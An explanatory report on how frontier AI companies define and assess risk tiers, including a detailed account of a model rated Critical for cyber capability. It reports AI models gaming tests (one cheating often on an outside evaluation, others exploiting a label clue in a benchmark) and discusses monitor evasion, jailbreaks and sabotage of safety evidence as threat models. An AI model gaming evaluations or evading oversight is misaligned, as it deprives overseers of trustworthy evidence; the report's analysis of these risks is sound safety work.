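# How reliable are the risk tiers in frontier AI safety frameworks?

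## What are risk tiers, and what would make them reliable?

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Most frameworks define one or more risk tiers, which are ordered levels of dangerous ability, often with names such as High and Critical. Each tier has its own safeguards, such as tighter security around the model, limits on who may use it, and filters on what it will answer. A company rates each kind of danger, or domain, separately. The usual domains are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research, so one model can be rated High for biological and chemical weapons but fall below every tier for cyberattack.

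### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It drew on an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, were developing. The dangers in question did not exist yet, and nobody could specify precautions for systems that had not been built. Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined the tier that its models then occupied and the next one up, and promised to define each further tier before its models reached the one below.

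Anthropic (2026) had hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. That evidence can persuade them only if they believe the risk tier is accurate.

OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated risk in four domains from Low to Critical. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks, to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated, and, in extreme cases, to withhold a model. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the frameworks contained capability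 thresholds.

Companies first used risk tiers for their own planning, but regulators have since taken up the idea, and the tiers now carry some legal weight. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

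### How a tier triggers safeguards

Frameworks rely on if-then commitments. The company starts with a threat model, a plausible way for the AI model to lead to severe harm. For example, a person with basic training in biology might use it to make a known pathogen. The company then uses the threat model to set a threshold, a description of the ability the AI model would need to make that harm possible, and tests whether the model has it. If it does, the company must have the matching safeguards in place or hold the model back. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its precautions could handle.

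OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework is concerned with harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 notice, and the rating required stronger safeguards. The company had already warned that the model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

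Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance the score on each that would suggest a model may have crossed it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials. No single score determines the finding, because OpenAI bases it on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

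Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers. So at both companies, the executives responsible for the business also make the final decision about how dangerous its product is.

### Capability, risk and safeguards

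Companies have used tier labels in three ways: to describe what a model can do, how much danger it poses, or how much protection it needs.

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded a model's risk twice, before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the second grade was Medium or below. The 2025 edition grades capability instead, so a High model stays High whatever its safeguards, and OpenAI separately assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) was primarily the name of a set of safety measures, although Anthropic also spoke loosely of an "ASL-3 model" until 2024. The Seoul text, from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, lets a company define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting.

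The three can diverge, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a company builds a model, Heron, that can coach someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of biology through making a known pathogen. Nobody retrains Heron over the following year.

| Event | What Heron can do | Risk it poses | Safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps Heron on an isolated server for thirty vetted staff | Coach a novice to a known pathogen | Low | Protection against theft |
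| The company releases it to the public, with filters on dangerous questions | The same | Higher, though the filters hold it down | Protection against theft, filters, monitoring of users |
| A trick that defeats the filters spreads online | The same | Much higher | The same kinds, with filters that withstand the trick |
| Governments stockpile an effective vaccine | The same | Lower | Possibly fewer |

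A capability label would be High in every row, while a risk label would rise twice and then fall. The companies' own rules would also treat the vaccine differently. Anthropic's first policy defined its levels by risk relative to a baseline, so a model could drop a level if biological defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. (Information that had spread through rival companies' models did not count, because counting it would encourage a race to the bottom.) OpenAI's 2025 threshold depends on whether the model helps a novice create the threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and a vaccine does not change that. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every fact about Heron and still give it different labels. Anyone checking a label first has to decide which of the three things they are checking.

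### Order without distance

Risk tiers form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the distances between ranks. In a race, for example, the winner may finish a tenth of a second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of the next runner. Critical ranks above High, but no company has established how much more dangerous it is, or whether the step between them is as large as the one from Medium to High in OpenAI's older scheme. This limits what arithmetic anyone can do with the labels.

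Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It recognised that its upper levels described AI systems that did not exist, whereas the highest biosafety levels include existing pathogens. A laboratory can compare a new virus with familiar ones at the same level, but an assessor of the first model to approach an upper tier has only a written description to use. In 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

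### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms light is highly reliable but not valid, because it gives the same wrong weight each time a person steps on it.

The same thing can happen to a test of an AI model. A model might get the same score on a multiple-choice virology quiz every week, and the score might reveal little about whether the model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic has reported a similar difficulty. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, and more runs of the same tests would not have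 helped. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement, gives reliability an exact form. It treats each score as a true value plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

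reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of error)

This share depends on both the test and the models being tested. For example, an exam might have random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across a mix of old and new models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20, its reliability is 400 ÷ 425, or about 0.94. Across competing models released around the same time, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5, its reliability is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. Frameworks apply to the newest and strongest models, which may well resemble the second group more than the first, so an exam that reliably tells weak models from strong ones may be much worse at telling strong ones apart.

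Sorting scores into tiers also makes testing errors matter more for models near a threshold, because error alone can change their tier. Models far from any threshold will keep their tier even if the testing is quite sloppy. The hard decisions are therefore about models near a threshold. For example, Anthropic found that some of its models had clearly approached one, but its staff remained unsure whether the models had passed it.

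### Four tests of a label

There are four ways to find out whether a tier is reliable, and each changes one thing while holding the rest still.

The simplest check of a tier's reliability is to test the same model again, with the same evaluator and the same threshold. Answers vary from run to run, so chance alone can change the result. The result can change more with elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through better tools, better prompts, more computing power or extra training. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model.

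A second evaluator can apply the same written threshold to the same model to check the first result. Two competent groups may still disagree when the evidence is mixed and the finding depends on judgement. Statisticians can measure how much evaluators agree after correcting for chance. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

A second company can assess the model under its own framework. Microsoft grades capabilities on four levels, from low to critical, OpenAI has kept only High and Critical since 2025, and Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. A shared label such as "High" is useful to the public only if it refers to similar capabilities in every framework that uses it.

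Finally, a model can change tier when someone applies a later version of the same framework to it, even if its abilities and the evidence about them have not changed. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the ninth, it again revised its threshold for automated research, which it said "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Failures on these tests mean different things. If a retest or a second evaluator gives a different answer about the same ability under the same wording, at least one answer is wrong. If the labels differ between two companies or two versions, each may be correct under its own definition, but a label from one can't be used for the other. A label could also pass all four tests and still be invalid if everyone relied on the same misleading quiz.

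### What a wrong tier costs

When a tier is too low, the company releases a model without the safeguards its abilities require. Correcting the tier later may not help, because the correction cannot undo the theft of a model, and OpenAI tracks only domains where the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A tier that is too high wastes money and time and denies legitimate researchers useful answers. The losses can be large. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development at the Critical tier until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 measures at early signs of self-replication, but in 2024 the company concluded that abilities at that level did not warrant them.

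When it is unclear which tier a model belongs in, there is a good case for choosing the higher one, because the worst outcome of rating a model too low is mass death, while the worst outcome of rating it too high is mostly delay and expense. Anthropic has done this, applying the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a higher tier would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, report that this incentive was one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Unlike random error, which scatters around the right answer, an incentive pushes every error the same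 way, and a retest by the same company would not expose the bias because the incentive would be the same. The rewritten policy no longer contains the commitment to pause, which makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a threshold but also means that the admission commits the company to less.

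## How do the companies define their tiers today?

Most thresholds are a sentence or two of ordinary English, so a model's tier can depend on how an assessor reads them. A few contain numbers, which leave less to interpretation but can measure the wrong thing.

### OpenAI

OpenAI still uses the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of that version, defines the two tiers in general terms. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open unprecedented new pathways. Each domain has its own thresholds for the tiers.

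| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the class that includes anthrax and smallpox; or, connected to laboratory equipment, makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
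| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
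| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A tier's general meaning does not always match its specific thresholds. For example, skilled human teams already find unknown flaws in well-protected software, so someone could argue that a model with the same ability only amplifies an existing pathway to harm. OpenAI's reason for calling this ability Critical is that a single attacker could use it to break into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

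The second test for Critical self-improvement can also be confirmed only after the safeguards should already have been in place. It requires a generation of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks. OpenAI could confirm that pace only after it had lasted several months.

OpenAI's safeguards differ by domain as well as by tier. A High rating in biology and chemistry requires tighter security controls and, before outside release, protection against misuse. OpenAI can provide that protection by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to people it trusts. A High rating in cybersecurity requires all of this and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes that nobody asked for. A High rating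 in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

The 2025 framework left the Critical safeguards to be specified later, and OpenAI worked them out as Astra approached the tier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stronger monitoring, alignment work and security for its research environments. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, reports that during development the company used stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored everything the model did (including its written reasoning), and used an alignment test that could block internal use. When it released Astra, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). Astra refused 91.5%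 of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI was still writing the rules after the release. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release.

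OpenAI also has a second set of tiers, numbered 1 to 3, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. In cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and Tier 1 covers weaker models. A separate set of tiers for loss of control rates autonomy and deception. At its Tier 2, for example, a model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring.

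The two documents use nearly the same wording for very different amounts of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harms with thousands of casualties, but the legal document also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. So readers can learn little from a threshold's wording about how much harm the company has in mind.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, lists four thresholds without sorting them into levels. None of them covers cyberattacks. The policy still uses the name ASL-3, but only for a set of protections that the company already has in place.

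Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now prevents most groups from developing new weapons of this kind.

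Anthropic defines much of that second threshold in footnotes. A well-resourced team means, for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. A "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm must be at least comparable to COVID-19. An assessor still has to judge whether the model replaces the specialist, but has much less discretion over the other terms.

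Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes misalignment covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. Such a system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, so a company could push an unchanged model over it by giving it more access. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

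Automated research is the only one of the four with numerical tests. In principle the threshold covers any field where very fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. Either of two findings is enough:

- Models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
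- AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double its earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal gains into one. If developers normally triple their computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, they make a ninefold gain each year. At double the rate, they would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models.

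The second comparison can decide the result. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Each year would then contain two years' worth of the progress people would have made alone, because 3 × 3 = 9. The model still would not cross the threshold, because ninefold is no faster than past progress. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, explaining that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, when progress is likely to keep accelerating. The test includes a number, but applying it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

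Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to apply itself from those it recommends to the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections: filters on dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, attack testing and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
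| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| High-stakes misalignment | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
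| Automated research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment checks, attack testing and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

The company cannot promise to follow the last column unilaterally, because it thinks the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. It still promises that if it has built, or is about to build, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

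Some of the planned safeguards are goals on which Anthropic publicly grades its progress, not firm commitments. It met one of these goals early, in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined.

### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google recommends a security level for each one, using the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google's "2+" level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

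| Critical Capability Level | Threshold | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of harm | 2+ |
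| Research acceleration | Has been used to speed up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Research automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

Google's acceleration threshold requires that the acceleration has already happened, so a model capable of causing it would not meet the threshold until Google had used the model and seen the effect.

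In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, to spot less extreme risks sooner. It announced the change in a note added on 17 April to an earlier post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, assesses that model against both Tracked Capability Levels and the higher levels.

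Google has defined two Tracked Capability Levels so far. One covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is very close to the Critical level for the same domain. Both levels for these weapons describe uplift to actors with low to medium resources in the same kind of scenario, but the Critical level involves severe harm and the Tracked level involves "significant but not severe harm". To choose between them, an assessor has to forecast how many people an attack would hurt, and a test of the model's knowledge of biology is not enough to make that forecast.

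Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level, to warn that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. A model that reaches a Critical level needs a safety case, which Google's governance bodies must accept before the model is released outside the company. The same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company for the two research levels. A model that reaches a Tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

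At every level, Google may accept less than the recommended security if other public models with similar abilities have weaker protection, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Two Google models at the same level could therefore get different protection.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, had three tiers for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the risk. It was High if it gave significant uplift towards such a scenario without enabling it, and Moderate if it did not give significant uplift. Meta would stop developing a Critical model, hold back a High one until safeguards reduced its risk to Moderate, and release a Moderate one with suitable safeguards. The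 word "uniquely" makes the top tier depend on what other tools exist, so Meta could argue that a model was not Critical if a rival had already released an equally capable one.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which used test scores as conditions for release. To guard against misuse, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it otherwise gives as true.

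Both of xAI's scores measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model could know enough to help a novice obtain a pathogen and still meet the first condition by refusing to answer. Such a score is useful evidence about safeguards, but it would no longer apply if someone stole the model and removed its refusals.

### The words that need judgement

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity with two conditions, but assessors must decide what almost every qualifying word in them means. The first concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The second concerns whole attacks that the model plans and carries out itself.

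| OpenAI's wording | What the assessor has to decide |
|---|---|
| "functional" | Must the exploit work every time, or once in a laboratory? |
| "all severity levels" | Is one grave flaw enough, or must the model find minor ones too? |
| "many" | Three systems, or thirty? Do two products from one maker count twice? |
| "hardened" | Is a fully updated home computer hardened, or only a system with a security team behind it? |
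| "critical" | Does a web browser count because hospitals use it, or only the controls of a power station? |
| "without human intervention" | May a person choose the target, install the tools or restart a stalled run? |
| "novel" | Is a new combination of known techniques novel, or must the technique itself be new? |
| "high level desired goal" | Is "get into this company's network" broad enough, or does it already give too much direction? |

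Part of the difference between the High and Critical tiers also depends on the word "reasonably". A High model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while a Critical model can attack "hardened" targets.

Astra's rating shows how the wording is applied. OpenAI reported that the model broke out of a hardened browser, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, and found two previously unknown flaws during a test on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These are impressive results against widely used software, but OpenAI did not specify how many critical systems count as "many", so whether a browser, an operating system and a browser engine are enough is a matter of interpretation.

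Small differences in how assessors read a condition can add up. The first condition contains the first six phrases in the table. If two assessors had a 90% chance of reading each phrase the same way, independently of the other phrases, they would agree on all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Their labels would differ less often than their readings, because the reading affects the label mainly for models near the threshold.

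Loose wording has reasonable arguments in its favor. A company that named twenty target systems in 2025 might have found by 2026 that attackers had moved on to others, and a developer could prepare its model for a fixed list or avoid testing anything outside it. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance partly because they could miss new risks, or be triggered well before a model became a real concern. But a definition can stay flexible and still be more exact than OpenAI's. Anthropic needed only a footnote to clarify the number of specialists, and a similar note on "many" would remove one source of disagreement without tying OpenAI to a particular test.

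### Scores as thresholds

Defining tiers by benchmark score would remove most of this interpretation. If the Critical tier started at 90% on a named test, anyone with the model, the test and the same instructions could apply the rule, and executives who disliked a result of 93% would find it hard to argue that the model was below the tier.

OpenAI's testing of Astra shows what could go wrong with such a rule. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the test material during training and be remembering answers instead of working them out, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version too, so its ability was real, but OpenAI could not have established this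 from the original score.

Even an uncontaminated score would have measured a different skill from the one in the Critical threshold, which requires the model to find new flaws. ExploitBench starts from flaws that people have already found. A model might excel at the benchmark but be poor at finding new flaws, and a rule based on the benchmark would give it the wrong tier every time. Also, because Astra's score was perfect, a later model could be much more dangerous and score no higher.

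xAI's use of MASK has the same weakness. A model that lies under pressure in conversation may be less trustworthy in general, but the test does not measure whether the model could escape its developers' control or would try to. The cut-off of one half was also xAI's choice, and nothing about the benchmark makes a model that lies in 49% of cases safe and one that lies in 51% dangerous.

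## What evidence moves a model from one tier to another?

Few thresholds contain a number, so companies treat test scores as evidence and leave the rating to people. The evidence comes from automated benchmarks, expert exercises, trials with volunteers and tests by outside organisations. In all of these, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Breaking into a well-defended system shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because its testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

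### From test to label

OpenAI wants its automated tests to estimate the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, so its policy is to use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as a flaw in a test. If no score reaches the mark set in advance, the group can rate the model below the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as an expert exercise or an outside evaluation.

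The group only advises OpenAI's leaders, who appoint its members and can act without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. These rules specify who decides and what they read, but not how much weight each kind of evidence should get.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Automated benchmarks are easy to repeat, and they let testers compare a model with people. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its mark for the High tier at 31%, roughly the score that only the best fifth of the group reached. Astra scored 55.78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So Astra answers such questions better than most specialists, but the High threshold concerns what a novice could do, and the score does not establish that a novice with Astra's help could carry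 out the experiments.

Safety training makes scores harder to interpret, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, against a mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This adjustment seems reasonable here, because Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%. But it can also make a model look more capable when it has only become more cautious. OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores more to safety training than to any new ability.

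A benchmark can also contain a clue that its designers overlooked. In one test, a model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models that only one would, but some interim versions inferred this from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI has since decided to retire the test.

Experts can give a model a task much closer to the real danger, watch it work for days and check whether an apparent success is genuine. But these exercises cover few targets and have no standard scoring. They are also hard for outsiders to repeat, especially when the company withholds details to protect software that hasn't been fixed yet.

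Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. The thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps someone, and these trials come closest to measuring that. But they are slow, and volunteers have to work on harmless substitutes for the real task. For Astra, OpenAI relied on earlier laboratory trials and acknowledged that further trials might change the rating.

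Outside testers bring their own methods and have less reason to want a particular answer, but they still depend on the company for access and sometimes for evidence. For example, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, could complete by itself. Sol cheated so often that METR did not consider the measurement robust. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that METR instead relied on other test results, and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

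### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier in cybersecurity for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited expert assessments and a few days of internal tests as the basis for this, but gave no scores. OpenAI kept testing Astra but paused internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

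The first result in that announcement was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each one, the model receives the flawed code and the change that fixed it, and has five attempts to turn the flaw into an attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. A model could therefore fail most of its attempts and still score 100%.

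The system card describes a case that supports OpenAI's suspicion of contamination. Astra could not build a working attack from the flaw in one task, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. This took skill, but the task was supposed to measure a different skill.

The 20 flaws in the replacement set became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to use these flaws to run its own code far more often than Sol did, and wrote much less text. During this test, it also found and used two unreported flaws. These are more relevant to the Critical threshold than either score, because they are evidence that Astra can discover flaws.

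OpenAI's experts tested discovery directly. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 AI assistants. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

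Sol had failed at this kind of work two months earlier. OpenAI ran it for days at a time against hardened software, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found promising flaws and built parts of attacks, but never a complete one. OpenAI attributed this to poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort and how to develop them. It rated Sol High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
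|---|---|---|
| Working out what compiled programs do without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Complete new attacks on hardened software, in OpenAI's own exercises | None | A browser and an operating system |

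The two models faced different exercises in the last row. OpenAI retired Sol's test before assessing Astra and published no result for Sol under Astra's conditions. Some of the difference could come from the set-up, although the large gaps on the shared tests suggest most of it is real.

OpenAI attributed its conclusion to the investigation as a whole, not to a single decisive result. The expert exercises are the best candidate for one, because they combined the threshold's main requirements: unknown flaws, hardened targets and no human guidance. They also produced complete attacks, which Sol's tests had not. Without the exercises, OpenAI would have had strong evidence that Astra was better than Sol, but much weaker evidence that it was Critical.

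The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra could attack browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The system card reports these results alongside the successes in OpenAI's own tests without explaining why they differ. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet and OpenAI's did, which might explain the difference, or Irregular may apply a stricter standard for "fully hardened". Either way, the rating depends heavily on two exercises that OpenAI designed, ran and judged itself.

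OpenAI published no numerical rule linking cyber scores to the Critical tier. In July it classed ExploitBench as "informational", meaning that the benchmark had no threshold score for High or Critical. By September it had also retired the two benchmarks it used for High, because models had become too good at them, and it gave no cut-offs for the new tests. So nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra would still have been rated Critical if it had broken the browser but not the operating system.

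Other developers also find such decisions difficult. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

### Astra's ratings in the other domains

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, and it did publish marks for those areas. In the table below, scores on the High tests count refusals as correct. Where OpenAI also ran a Critical test on a version of Astra without the usual refusals, the table gives the better of the two results.

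| What the test measures | Tier | Mark | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 63.11% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.46% |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells form | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
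| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as viruses of bacteria evolve | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four marks for the High tier, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. If OpenAI had not adjusted for refusals, Astra would have passed only two. The company also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative.

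Astra passed none of the Critical marks, so OpenAI kept it below that tier. Three of the marks are preliminary because OpenAI described them as difficult to set and chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The tests also cover only part of the threshold. All four concern the design of new biological agents, and none measures laboratory automation, the threshold's other route to Critical, although OpenAI has named it as something to monitor.

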